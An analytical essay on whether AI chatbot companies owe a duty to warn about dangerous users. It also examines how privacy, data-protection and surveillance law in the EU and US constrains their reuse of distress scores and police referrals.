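In a court filing that became public on 7 December 2026, OpenAI denied that developing ChatGPT gives it a psychotherapist's special duty to warn, 凤凰网 reports. In a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it similarly argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

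OpenAI has a good argument under *Tarasoff* itself that it has no duty to warn. The campus police knew about Poddar's threat and had him in custody, yet the court ruled that they had no duty to warn Tarasoff because they had no special relationship with him or with her. A company that reads a user's threat and bans the account has a relationship with that user that looks more like a police officer's than a therapist's.

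A chatbot, however, can spend months encouraging someone to confide in it, which the campus police never did with Poddar. Lior argues that courts could extend the duty to such relationships case by case. She adds that AI companies would find it easier to comply than therapists would, because their legal duties of confidentiality are weaker. This addresses the objection that a warning would break a professional promise, but not Clark's argument, which depends on what people expect when they decide whether to speak. Many users expect privacy whatever the law says.

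OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested that conversations with AI might deserve the same kind of legal protection as conversations with therapists. Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026) reports that Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, replied that this protection would not necessarily hold when someone is about to be harmed. A court that accepted the comparison with therapy would probably accept the exceptions too, which makes Altman's suggestion awkward for OpenAI.

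The families may not need to show a special relationship if ChatGPT made the attack more likely. The *Tarasoff* court required one before holding someone liable for failing to control or warn about another person, but everyone owes some care to people their own conduct endangers. The families accuse OpenAI of aiding the shooter as well as of negligence. OpenAI says they have quoted the conversations selectively, and that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. The duty to warn matters most if OpenAI is right, because the main remaining reason to blame it would be its failure to warn.

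### What could the company foresee?

The judges called foreseeability the most important factor in deciding whether someone owes a duty. In Moore's case it was hardly in dispute, because he had concluded that Poddar was dangerous. OpenAI decided that Van Rootselaar's account did not meet its threshold for a police referral. But British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. Under Mosk's narrower rule, the outcome could depend on whether the staff's view or the leadership's counts as the company's conclusion.

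Under the majority's rule, a court would also ask what OpenAI should have concluded. A court judges a therapist by the standards of a profession with degrees, licenses and a research literature. Content reviewers have no comparable standards, and Fortune (2026) points out that neither they nor AI systems are clinicians. A court could look at how other AI companies handle similar cases, but that comparison would excuse carelessness if the whole industry shared it.

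In March 2026, the father of Jonathan Gavalas sued Google over his son's suicide, alleging that Gemini had encouraged it. He also alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, and that Google never restricted it. Lior thinks this could support a duty to protect. One flag would prove very little, but 38 on a single account are a strong reason for a person to read the conversations, though they don't establish what that person would have concluded. OpenAI's figure of 1,800 refusals is similarly inconclusive. The company offers it as evidence that ChatGPT behaved responsibly, but the families could cite it as 1,800 occasions to notice that something was wrong.

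### Who would the company warn?

Poddar hadn't named Tarasoff, but the duty applied because Moore could have identified her. In a later case, *Thompson v. County of Alameda*, the same court limited the duty to threats against a clearly defined victim or group. Zhou's threats against his former girlfriend would easily meet that test, but Van Rootselaar's conversations might not. OpenAI banned her after she repeatedly described scenarios involving gun violence, and the published accounts of the ban don't mention a named target.

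The message about the brother is in between. Anyone who knows the user could identify the brother, but OpenAI might have only an email address and a rough location. It probably couldn't warn the brother itself, but it could give this information to the police, who could identify the user and then warn the brother. In practice, a duty to warn potential victims would often become a duty to report users to the police. That undercuts the court's reasoning that a warning is acceptable partly because it does not take away the patient's liberty.

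When the user is the person in danger, there is nobody else to warn. Lior suggests that adults might have to name an emergency contact, which ChatGPT's Trusted Contact now lets them do voluntarily.

### Would a duty make people safer?

A duty to warn would change how companies weigh missed attacks against false reports. If a missed attacker cost a company $50 million in damages and a police referral cost it $500 in staff time, reporting a user would save the company money whenever the chance of an attack was greater than 1 in 100,000. These figures are invented, but the problem is real, because the user bears nearly all the harm of a false report and usually can't sue over it. New York already has a broad reporting rule for mental health providers. Its SAFE Act requires them to report patients who are "likely" to cause harm, and about 75,000 people ended up in the resulting database, according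 to the medical news site MDedge.

Fortune and Lior both warn that companies might monitor less to avoid a duty that depends on what they know. Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as a defense, since the danger is now well known. That seems likely for a company that switches its detectors off, but it would be harder to prove that a company had quietly raised a detection threshold to avoid learning about borderline cases.

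A user who wants to discuss violence can also move to a less careful service, or to an open model on their own computer that no company monitors. OpenAI says that Van Rootselaar complained about a new version of ChatGPT in autumn 2025, after it had repeatedly steered her toward safer topics. She had already got around her ban by opening a second account. She wrote that she would use other AI tools, and her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90%. She was reacting to ChatGPT's replies rather than to surveillance, and one case proves little.

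A court could avoid some of these problems by requiring reasonable care only when trained reviewers have concluded that a user seriously threatens an identifiable person. This narrow duty is close to Mosk's rule and would not require companies to scan more conversations. It would probably have covered Zhou, whom OpenAI reported anyway, but might not have covered Van Rootselaar, so the families would gain little from it.

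### Did duties to warn increase homicides?

The economist Griffin Edwards tested Clark's prediction by comparing American states. His *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, a 2011 dissertation, covers 1981 to 2003, when most states adopted or changed their rules. In simplified form, his model is

h = α·m + β·d + controls + state effect + year effect + error,

where h is the logarithm of a state's homicide rate in a given year. The variable m is 1 if the state requires therapists to warn and 0 if it doesn't, and d does the same for states that merely permit warnings. The state effect absorbs lasting differences, such as Louisiana having more killings than Vermont, and the year effect absorbs national trends. The model therefore estimates whether homicides rose in a state after it introduced a duty, compared with what happened elsewhere. Edwards also controlled for unemployment,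 police spending, suicide rates and many other factors, and allowed each state its own trend.

Mandatory duties to warn were associated with about 5% more homicides. In the published version of the study, Edwards (2014) puts the increase at 0.4 per 100,000 people, or about 40 more killings a year in a state of 10 million. Permissive laws had no statistically significant effect, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule out harm.

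Several checks support the result. The association was larger when Edwards left out killings by strangers, as expected if the laws matter mainly when a patient knows the victim. The laws did not predict manslaughter, and they had no consistent relationship with robbery, larceny or car theft. Homicides also did not rise in the two years before a law took effect.

Edwards's result is still open to doubt, for good reasons. States did not adopt these laws at random, and the period includes the crack epidemic, which hit some states much harder than others and which Edwards could measure only roughly. Economists have since shown that models of this kind can mislead when states adopt a law at different times and its effect changes over the years. The study also has no data on whether patients avoided therapy or hid their thoughts, so it doesn't test Clark's explanation directly.

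The size of the effect is surprising as well. Edwards cites an estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides in Britain. If the American share were similar, killings by this group would have to rise by half to increase the total by 5%. Edwards argues that the relevant group also includes people who would have sought treatment under a different law. That makes the result more plausible, but nobody knows how many such people there are.

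The study gives serious reason not to assume that a duty to warn saves lives, but it is too weak to establish that such a duty causes deaths. Huey (2015) argued that any change to these laws would need support from research, including research on other countries and on states that never adopted them.

### What people hold back

Surveys give more direct, though weaker, evidence about disclosure. Edwards cites a 1978 survey in which a quarter of therapists reported that patients had become more reluctant to discuss violent thoughts. In a 1993 survey, 60% thought patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to share sensitive information. Edwards notes that therapists had a reason to exaggerate, since they wanted to get rid of a law that exposed them to lawsuits. They were also describing their patients' reluctance secondhand.

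There seems to be no published survey or experiment on what people withhold from a chatbot once they know a company monitors it. APPSO suggests that users who turn to chatbots for emotional support may start censoring themselves, but offers no data. The closest comparison is the survey in which students said school monitoring made them hide their true thoughts.

Researchers could study the effect fairly easily by randomly assigning volunteers to see either a plain notice that staff may read conversations about violence or suicide, or an ordinary privacy notice, and then comparing what the volunteers disclose. AI companies could also learn something from data they already have. For example, OpenAI could check whether fewer users mentioned violent or suicidal thoughts in the weeks after Zhou's case was widely reported in August 2026. A steady rate would be somewhat reassuring, though a fall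 wouldn't prove that people had stopped confiding.

Clark's argument also applies less directly to chatbots than to therapy. A patient who stops talking to a therapist may lose treatment that would have prevented violence. A chatbot isn't a treatment, and it may make things worse for some users. Users who stop talking to a chatbot lose the most when it would have persuaded them to see a therapist, or when it is the only place they have admitted what they are thinking.

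### Serving the patient and the institution

Clinicians sometimes have duties to both a patient and an institution whose interests differ, a conflict known in medical ethics as dual loyalty. A prison psychiatrist, for example, may treat an inmate and also have to tell the prison whether he is dangerous. Moore faced a similar conflict because he was Poddar's therapist but worked for the university. When Powelson overruled him, he apparently gave way. The court speculated that he might have respected Powelson's judgment or "feared for his future at the hospital". British Columbia similarly alleges that staff at OpenAI wanted to act and their superiors said no.

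Medicine has some ways to limit the problem. Clinicians can explain at the start what they might have to report, and many therapists do so in conversation and in a signed agreement. An institution can also have one person treat the patient and another assess the danger the patient poses, so that the patient knows which one they are talking to.

A chatbot that comforts a user while a detector scores the conversation combines both roles. The model has no career to protect, so the conflict comes from how the company designed the system, but the user is in much the same position as Moore's patient. A chatbot that seems more sympathetic is likely to collect more evidence. Suppose it replies sympathetically to the person who wrote about their brother, then asks what they want to happen to him, as a therapist might. If the user answers, "I want him to be scared of me", the model can use the answer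 to respond more carefully, but the answer also raises the risk score and may send the conversation to a reviewer.

Using a separate probe to produce the score doesn't remove the conflict, because the same company receives the score. The user cares about who will see it and what they can do with it.

When therapists explain the limits of confidentiality, patients can decide what to say. AI companies generally put this information in policies that few people read before a crisis. They could instead display a short notice when a conversation turns to harming someone, before any questions about a possible victim. Some users would then stop talking, and a few of them might be dangerous. Therapists accept the same risk when they explain what they may have to report.

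## Privacy law on reusing a distress signal

A chatbot company usually has no professional duty of confidentiality to its users, so the main legal limits on what it does with a distress score come from privacy law. If the person whose message about their brother scored 0.83 lives in France, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies as soon as the company calculates the score. If the same person lives in the United States, federal privacy law mostly does not regulate the score until the company discloses something to an outsider.

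### Is the score health data?

The GDPR covers personal data, which means any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. A score stored with an account name or email address clearly qualifies. The activations used to compute it probably do too, for as long as they exist, because the company can link them to the account. The regulation would still apply if the company deleted the score after a second.

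Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies. In 2022, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), ruled on a Lithuanian law that required people in public service to declare their private interests for publication online (case C-184/20). The declarations could include a partner's name, from which readers could deduce a person's sexual orientation. The court therefore extended Article 9 to any data "liable indirectly to reveal" a sensitive fact, as Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains. The ruling makes it hard for a company to argue that a danger score falls outside Article 9 because it only describes a message and isn't a diagnosis.

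The CJEU went further in *Lindenapotheke* (2024), which concerned a German pharmacist who sold medicines on Amazon. It ruled that customers' orders were health data, even for medicines that need no prescription and even though a customer might be buying for someone else. Data qualifies if it can reveal someone's health "by means of an intellectual operation involving collation or deduction", regardless of whether the deduction is correct or the company wanted to make it.

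A distress detector makes such deductions on purpose. Under the court's reasoning, the 0.83 score is very likely health data even if most flags at that threshold are false, and a novelist whom the detector wrongly flags has the same protection as someone in danger. If a user describes a sister's suicide attempt, the company also holds health data about the sister, who may never have used the chatbot. Brooks, in *May you inadvertently be processing special category data*, contrasts this approach with British guidance, which takes a company's intent into account. The difference hardly matters for a distress detector, because the company intends to find out how the user is feeling.

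A score for anger alone might not count as health data. But if the company records it as a suspected threat, it could come under Article 10, which restricts the processing of data about criminal offences.

### A legal ground for each use

To process health data, a company needs both a legal basis from Article 6 and an exception from Article 9. The table shows the most plausible grounds for each use of the score.

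| Use | Basis under Article 6 | Exception under Article 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | Consent or legitimate interests | Explicit consent |
| Alert to a chosen contact | Consent | Explicit consent |
| Account ban | Contract or legitimate interests | Explicit consent, or a law serving a substantial public interest |
| Police referral | Vital interests, a legal obligation or, in individual cases, legitimate interests | Vital interests if the user can't consent, or a law serving a substantial public interest |

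The "vital interests" basis in Article 6 allows processing that is necessary to protect someone's life, such as that of a suicidal user. For health data, the matching exception in Article 9 also requires that the person be physically or legally incapable of giving consent, as an unconscious patient is. An adult who is typing full sentences generally doesn't qualify, however upset they are, because the company could ask for their consent. Someone in severe psychosis might qualify, as might a user who has described an attempt and stopped responding.

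Even then, the exception covers the emergency but not the routine scanning that detected it. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, a 2023 case about Facebook, the CJEU held that a commercial social network can't justify its data processing in general on the grounds that it might save lives. A chatbot company that scans everyone would face the same objection.

Explicit consent is the best legal ground for using a distress signal to help the user. In *Lindenapotheke*, the CJEU described it as agreement to specific uses that the company has explained accurately, fully and in terms that are easy to understand. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, which users set up themselves, comes fairly close to this. A help banner that covers all users is harder to base on consent, because the detector has to scan a conversation before it can tell who needs help. A company could ask all users for consent at sign-up,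 but they would have to be free to refuse, and the detector would then miss some of the people it was built to help. Article 9 also has a healthcare exception, but it requires a health professional or someone else bound by secrecy, and a chatbot conversation normally involves neither.

Police referrals raise a different problem. In the Facebook case, the court held that a private company has, in principle, no legitimate interest in processing data to help the police prevent crime, because that isn't its business. Yet the GDPR's preamble describes reporting a possible crime to the authorities in an individual case as a legitimate interest. Both can hold if a company may report a threat it comes across, but may search everyone's conversations for people to report only if a law provides for it. The EU's Digital Services Act may partly do this. It requires hosting services to tell the authorities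 when they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life, though it is debatable whether a chatbot that stores conversations is a hosting service.

This is a strict reading. Taken literally, Article 9 would stop a chatbot from answering a question about a headache without the user's explicit consent, but European regulators have generally let chatbots operate without such consent. They may be less lenient about a system designed to identify vulnerable people, since the Irish regulator's doubts about Facebook's suicide detector kept the full version out of the EU.

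### From care to moderation to the police

Article 5(1)(b) contains the purpose limitation rule. As the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) quotes it, a company must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process it further in a way that is incompatible with them. Article 6(4) lists what a company has to consider when deciding whether a new purpose is compatible:

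- the link between the old purpose and the new one;
- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the person;
- the nature of the data, especially whether it concerns health or crime;
- the possible consequences for the person;
- safeguards such as encryption.

Suppose the company scored the message about the brother on Monday, solely to decide whether to show a helpline. On Wednesday, an employee who handles account bans asks for the score. There is some link between the two uses, since both concern safety. But the user confided in the chatbot while in despair, the score is probably health data, and the user could lose their account instead of being shown a helpline. Even if the score were encrypted, the company would have a weak case that the second use is compatible with the first.

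The company's case would be even weaker if it sent Monday's score to the police. The user could be arrested, and few people who see a helpline banner expect the same flag to bring police to their home. Those expectations matter legally because the CJEU, in a 2022 case about the Hungarian internet provider Digi, tied the compatibility test to what customers could legitimately expect. A company can avoid the test if the user consents to the new purpose or if a law authorizes the change for reasons such as public security. It must also tell the user about a new purpose before using the data for it.

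One way a company can get around purpose limitation is to announce all three purposes at the start, so that a police referral isn't a new purpose. The purposes still have to be specific, and European regulators warned in 2013 that phrases such as "improving users' experience" are usually too vague. But a clear sentence about reporting threats in a privacy policy would probably pass, even if hardly anyone read it.

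The company can also ignore the care flag and rescan the conversation with a threat detector. Purpose limitation applies to the text too, but if the company collected the text partly to enforce its rules, it doesn't need the earlier score to check for violations. Strict limits on reusing distress flags would therefore protect the user much less than they seem to if the company can produce an equivalent flag from the text. The second scan would still need its own legal basis and, where it revealed something about the user's health, its own exception under Article 9.

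### When a score counts as a decision

A company may reply that a score is not a decision, because a person reviews it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, tried a similar argument in *OQ v Land Hessen*, saying that it only provided information and that its customers made the decisions. A woman, called OQ in the judgment, had been refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it was calculated, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

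Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU ruled that SCHUFA's credit score was such a decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because SCHUFA could refuse to explain the score on the grounds that it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on the German court's factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

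How reviewers handle flags therefore matters more than whether a company has reviewers. If they ban nearly everyone the detector flags after a glance at each case, a court could well conclude that the score determines the outcome. The score probably doesn't if reviewers read the conversations and dismiss most of the flags. The judges didn't set a percentage of flags that reviewers must dismiss. A company that wanted to rely on human review would need to record how often its reviewers reject the detector's flags.

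The ruling matters most when a score leaves the company. If OpenAI sent the police a risk rating and officers acted on it without reading the conversation, the officers would be in the bank's position, relying on a number they couldn't explain. OpenAI's reviewers examine a case before a referral, which makes this less likely. Article 22 doesn't apply to a helpline banner, which is fully automatic but has too little effect on the user. An automatic ban is harder to classify, because losing access to a chatbot would affect some people much more seriously than others.

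If Article 22 applies, it prohibits the decision unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it or the user has explicitly consented. A decision based on health data requires either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards. The user can normally also demand human review and contest the outcome. According to the GDPR's preamble, such decisions should not concern children, which makes any automatic measure aimed at teenagers harder to justify.

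The user is also entitled to meaningful information about how the system reached its result. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU held that disclosing a complex formula is not enough. A probe's formula is simple, but the user would learn nothing useful from a list of its 1,024 weights. The company would have to explain which parts of the conversation raised the score and why, which is harder with a probe than with a list of phrases.

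### The AI Act's gap for typed text

The EU AI Act's special rules for emotion recognition apply to systems that identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about physical or behavioral characteristics such as a face or a voice. The words someone types are not biometric data, so the rules would not cover a distress probe that relies only on typed text. *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, a summary by the law firm CMS, lists systems that infer emotions from written text among those outside the Act's ban on some uses of emotion recognition.

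Using activations doesn't change this, because if the model received only text, a probe still infers the user's feelings from text, even if the activations reveal a great deal about them. However, HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* notes that the guidelines treat inferring emotions from keystrokes as biometric. The rules could therefore cover a detector that measures the pauses between letters but not one that reads the words, even when the user types the same sentence.

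The EU AI Act's definition of an emotion recognition system is harder to apply to voice conversations. If the chatbot turns speech into text and the detector reads only the transcript, the definition probably still doesn't cover the system. If the model processes the sound directly, its activations can reflect a shaking voice as well as the words, and the definition probably covers a probe that uses them to infer distress. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) discusses the similar case of sentiment analysis on sales calls.

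The strictest rule is the EU's ban on inferring emotions in workplaces and schools, in force since February 2025, with an exception for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret that exception narrowly, so a voice system that looks for depression among pupils would still be illegal. The ban would not cover software that scans pupils' essays for despair, as Gaggle's does in American schools, but the GDPR would still apply.

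The EU AI Act's ban covers only emotions, but its definition of an emotion recognition system also includes intentions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* criticizes the Act for not explaining how to tell the two apart when one system can detect both. Suicidal planning involves an intention and usually a great deal of emotion, so a company could describe a voice detector for it as detecting either one, depending on which rule it wanted to avoid.

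Outside workplaces and schools, the Act permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. Since 2 August 2026, organizations using it have had to tell people about it. The heavier duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight, were due to start the same day. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in the National Law Review, reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition. None of these emotion rules applies to a detector that reads only what people type.

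### Health privacy in the United States

HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, applies mainly to health insurers, to doctors and hospitals that bill electronically, and to companies that handle data for them. Someone who opens ChatGPT or Claude at home and writes about suicide is not dealing with any of these, although many Americans assume HIPAA protects anything they disclose about their health. If a hospital supplied the same chatbot to its patients, HIPAA would usually apply, so the same words can be protected differently depending on who provides the service.

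Lubbe and Epstein (2025) point out in *Young People Are Using ChatGPT for Therapy* that chatbot conversations also lack the legal privilege that can keep a therapist's notes out of court. Even HIPAA allows a doctor to disclose information in good faith to prevent a serious and imminent threat, and chatbot companies say they do much the same.

Some states have begun to fill the gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in March 2024, protects information that identifies a person's past, present or future physical or mental health. The act expressly covers health information that a company derives from other data, for example with machine learning, so it seems to cover a distress score. Nevada has a similar law.

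In Washington, a company needs the user's consent to collect health data unless the data is necessary for a service the user asked for. It needs separate consent to share the data and a signed authorization to sell it. A company could argue that watching for distress is part of providing a safe chatbot. This argument seems reasonable for a detector that only makes replies more careful, but much less reasonable for keeping a lasting record of who has been suicidal. Users can demand that the company delete their data. They can also sue under the state's consumer protection law, a right that few American privacy laws give them.

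The act gives the user in the example less protection against moderation and police referral, because it doesn't prevent a company from using or disclosing health data to detect harassment or illegal activity, or to report those responsible. A credible threat against the brother would probably fit this exemption, but despair alone wouldn't, because suicide isn't a crime. The company would therefore have a clearer right to report the angry sentence than the desperate one. To request a welfare check for a suicidal user, it would have to rely on consent or federal law.

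### Disclosing conversations in an emergency

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 contains the main federal rule on voluntarily giving users' conversations to the police. Under section 2702, which Combs Waterkotte's *Chapter 121* reproduces, a company that provides a communication or computing service to the public "shall not knowingly divulge" the contents of users' communications. An exception lets the company disclose them to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person requires disclosure without delay. As in Anthropic's privacy policy, "any person" includes a suicidal user.

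OpenAI (2024) used almost the same test in its policy for law enforcement. If the act applies to chatbots, it could limit how far companies can relax their criteria. A reviewer who thought a user might attack someone within a year would struggle to call that an emergency requiring disclosure without delay. Anthropic's privacy policy also allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to property, which the emergency exception doesn't cover. The company could argue that users consented by accepting the policy, since the act also has an exception for consent.

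Legal scholars have made a good case that the act covers chatbots. Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, argue that a prompt can be a communication even though no other person receives it. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, adds that courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years. On this view, a chatbot's replies are protected content, like the user's prompts. Pfefferkorn also cites a warrant for ChatGPT data in which a federal agent relied on the act, but acknowledges that the agent may have copied the language from a template.

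Other lawyers are less certain. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that speakers at a 2026 privacy conference thought the act probably covered many chatbots, but warned that its outdated definitions could lead a court to disagree. Judge Corley's finding against OpenAI in the Tumbler Ridge litigation shows that this risk is real.

A California case suggests one way a court could reach that result. Adrian Pina, charged with murdering his brother, sought data from the brother's social media accounts for his defense. Meta and Snap argued that the Stored Communications Act prevented them from handing it over. In 2024, the California Court of Appeal ruled that the act didn't apply, because the companies could access and use their customers' information for their own business purposes. The EFF, a digital rights group, objected that this reading would strip most modern services of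 the act's protection, and urged the state's supreme court to reverse it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also argued for keeping the protection, in a brief described in its *Snap Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County* (2025).

Under the appeal court's reasoning, the act might not protect conversations that a company reads to train models or study its users. Scanning conversations for distress could also weigh against protection, although a company could reasonably argue that scanning is part of the service. If the act doesn't apply, a company can give conversations to the police even when there is no emergency, limited only by its own promises and state law. Uncertainty about a 40-year-old definition therefore matters more to users than small differences in companies' referral policies.

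The act limits only disclosure. A company that uses a flag to change a reply, show a banner or ban an account hasn't given anything to an outsider, so section 2702 doesn't restrict it.

### When scanning becomes a government search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people only from unreasonable searches by the government. If a company searches its users' conversations for its own reasons, the amendment doesn't apply, and the police may look without a warrant at what the company found, but may not go further than the company did. The leading case is *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), in which employees of a delivery firm opened a damaged package, found white powder and called federal agents.

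*United States v. Ackerman*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2016, shows how easily investigators can search more than a company already has. AOL's filter matched one of four images attached to an email with a known image of child abuse. AOL sent the email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports, where an analyst opened the message and all four attachments. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, wrote that the center was part of the government or acted as its agent, and that it had searched more than AOL had. The courts later admitted the evidence anyway because they found that the investigators had acted in good faith.

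Risk detectors make the problem worse because a score of 0.83 is far less certain than an image match. An image match is almost certain to be right, and some courts have allowed the police to open a matched file on that basis, although another appeals court disagreed in *United States v. Wilson* (2021). If a company sent the police conversations that only a detector had scanned, officers who read them would probably be conducting a new search. Human review before a referral therefore has a legal benefit as well as a practical one, but the legal benefit covers only what the reviewers read. If they read one alarming conversation and sent two months of messages, a defense lawyer could challenge the rest.

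AOL's own scanning raised no constitutional problem, because federal law requires companies to report child abuse material they find but explicitly doesn't require them to look for it. If a law instead ordered chatbot companies to scan every conversation for threats and report the results to the police, courts might treat every scan as a search without a warrant, and a judge could then exclude a real attacker's messages from the trial. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court held that drug tests by private railroads could count as government searches when federal rules strongly encouraged them. A company that scanned under a legal order would look even more like an agent of the state. A law that only required companies to show users a helpline would be much less of a problem, because the police would receive nothing.

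Detectors also leave records that investigators can demand. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a September 2025 warrant in which investigators asked OpenAI for one suspect's account, which they identified by an unusual prompt about Sherlock Holmes meeting a Star Trek character. Pfefferkorn warns that the same technique could identify everyone who had entered a particular prompt. Stored flags would make it easy to request even more, such as a list of everyone in one county whom the detector had flagged for violence in the week before a shooting. The company would have no such list to hand over if it had deleted the flags.

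Courts have not settled how well the Constitution protects chatbot records against such demands. Under an older rule, people lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court narrowed that rule in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) reports that the Court held, six to three, that police conduct a search when they obtain cell phone location data through a warrant covering everyone near a crime scene. Best Lawyers cautions that *Chatrie* was about location and that *United States v. Warshak*, a 2010 appeals ruling that protected emails held by a provider, is a better precedent for chats. Neither ruling limits what a company can disclose voluntarily.

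### Two services that reused what people confided

Crisis Text Line, an American charity, answers text messages from people in crisis, many of them suicidal. In 2018 it launched a company, Loris.ai, which used insights from those conversations to build software that helps customer service staff sound more empathetic. The charity owned part of the company and stood to share in its revenue. The charity removed names and other identifying details before sharing the data, and it disclosed the sharing in its terms of service.

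When Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022, many people were appalled that a company could profit from messages sent in despair. Crisis Text Line initially defended the sharing, but ended it within days and asked Loris to delete the data. The researcher danah boyd, a board member, wrote that the charity had been wrong. Anonymization had reduced the risk to individual texters, but it didn't address the complaint that people seeking help hadn't meaningfully agreed to let their messages be used to train sales software. Deleting the data also couldn't remove whatever Loris had already learned from it.

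Publicity, rather than a court or regulator, ended the arrangement. HIPAA generally doesn't cover a free texting service that doesn't bill insurers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has little authority over charities. Washington State's health-data law, which has no exemption for nonprofits, didn't exist yet.

The FTC could act against BetterHelp because BetterHelp was a business. The company sells online therapy, and it asked people who signed up about their mental health, including whether they had been suicidal. It promised to keep this information private. According to the FTC's 2023 complaint, BetterHelp gave users' email addresses and some of their questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat and other companies to target advertising. Much of what it shared was only a list of addresses, but even that list revealed that the people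 on it had sought therapy. A list of accounts flagged by a distress detector would be at least as revealing.

BetterHelp settled without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC's order bans it from sharing health data for advertising and requires it to get express consent before disclosing such data for many other purposes. BetterHelp must also ask recipients to delete the data they received. The company paid $7.8 million, less than $10 for each of the roughly 800,000 customers eligible for refunds, when a week of its therapy cost $60 to $90. The order came years after much of the sharing, and the payment was small compensation for exposing that someone had needed a therapist.

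The strongest part of the FTC's case was that BetterHelp had broken explicit promises. A chatbot company that promises less is harder to accuse of this. Anthropic promises no consequences for using crisis resources, but that promise doesn't cover the flag that triggers the crisis banner, so using the flag in an account review wouldn't clearly break it. Making no promise isn't a complete defense, because the FTC also accused BetterHelp of acting unfairly by disclosing health data without express consent. That charge could apply to a company that sold its distress flags to advertisers, but it would be much harder to apply to one that reported a credible threat to the police.

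## Laws that require chatbots to detect people in crisis

Privacy law mostly limits what a company may do with a distress signal once it has one, but some legislatures now want companies to look for distress. Laws in force in California and New York require companion chatbots, which can simulate a continuing relationship with a user, to respond when the user expresses suicidal thoughts. A Canadian bill would also cover threats to other people. The table compares what each measure requires.

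| | California: SB 243 | New York: section 1701 | Canada: Bill C-34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force since November 2025 | In committee in December 2026 |
| What must the company detect? | Suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm | Suicidal ideation or self-harm | Suicidal ideation, or an intention to self-harm or to kill or seriously injure someone |
| What must it then do? | Refer the user to a crisis service | Refer the user to a crisis service | Interrupt the chat and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people |
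| Whom must it tell? | The user, plus a yearly count to the state | The user | The user, plus a safety plan for the regulator and the public |
| What may it do with the flag? | No limit, but reports to the state can't identify users | No limit | No specific limit on the company's own reuse |
| Who enforces it? | Users who suffer an injury can sue | The attorney general | A new regulator |

None of the three requires a company to notify parents or the police about a particular user, although the Canadian bill would specify when companies should contact the police.

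### California counts referrals

California's SB 243 bars companies from operating a companion chatbot without a protocol for suicide and self-harm, which they must publish on their websites. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the company must refer them to a service such as a crisis line. From 1 July 2027, companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*. The report covers the company's protocols and the number of crisis referrals it made in the previous calendar year. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* prohibits personal information in these reports and requires the office to publish the data.

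According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill required companies to count how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject, and to submit to regular independent audits. Lawmakers later replaced both counts with the number of referrals and dropped the audits.

The number of referrals is a poor measure of how well a detector works. Suppose two companies each have 100,000 users, of whom 1,000 are suicidal, and each flagged user gets one referral. The first company's detector catches 900 of the suicidal users and wrongly flags 990 other people. The second catches 500 and wrongly flags 1,390. Both companies would report 1,890 referrals, although the second missed five times as many suicidal users.

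SB 243 also requires companies to "use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", without defining the phrase. The requirement is odd because it applies to a report that no longer contains any measure of suicidal ideation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* interprets it as covering how companies detect suicidal thoughts. If that interpretation were applied strictly, a company would have to check its detector against clinical interviews or later events, which none of the probe studies described earlier did. A looser application would let the company cite a published questionnaire without changing its methods.

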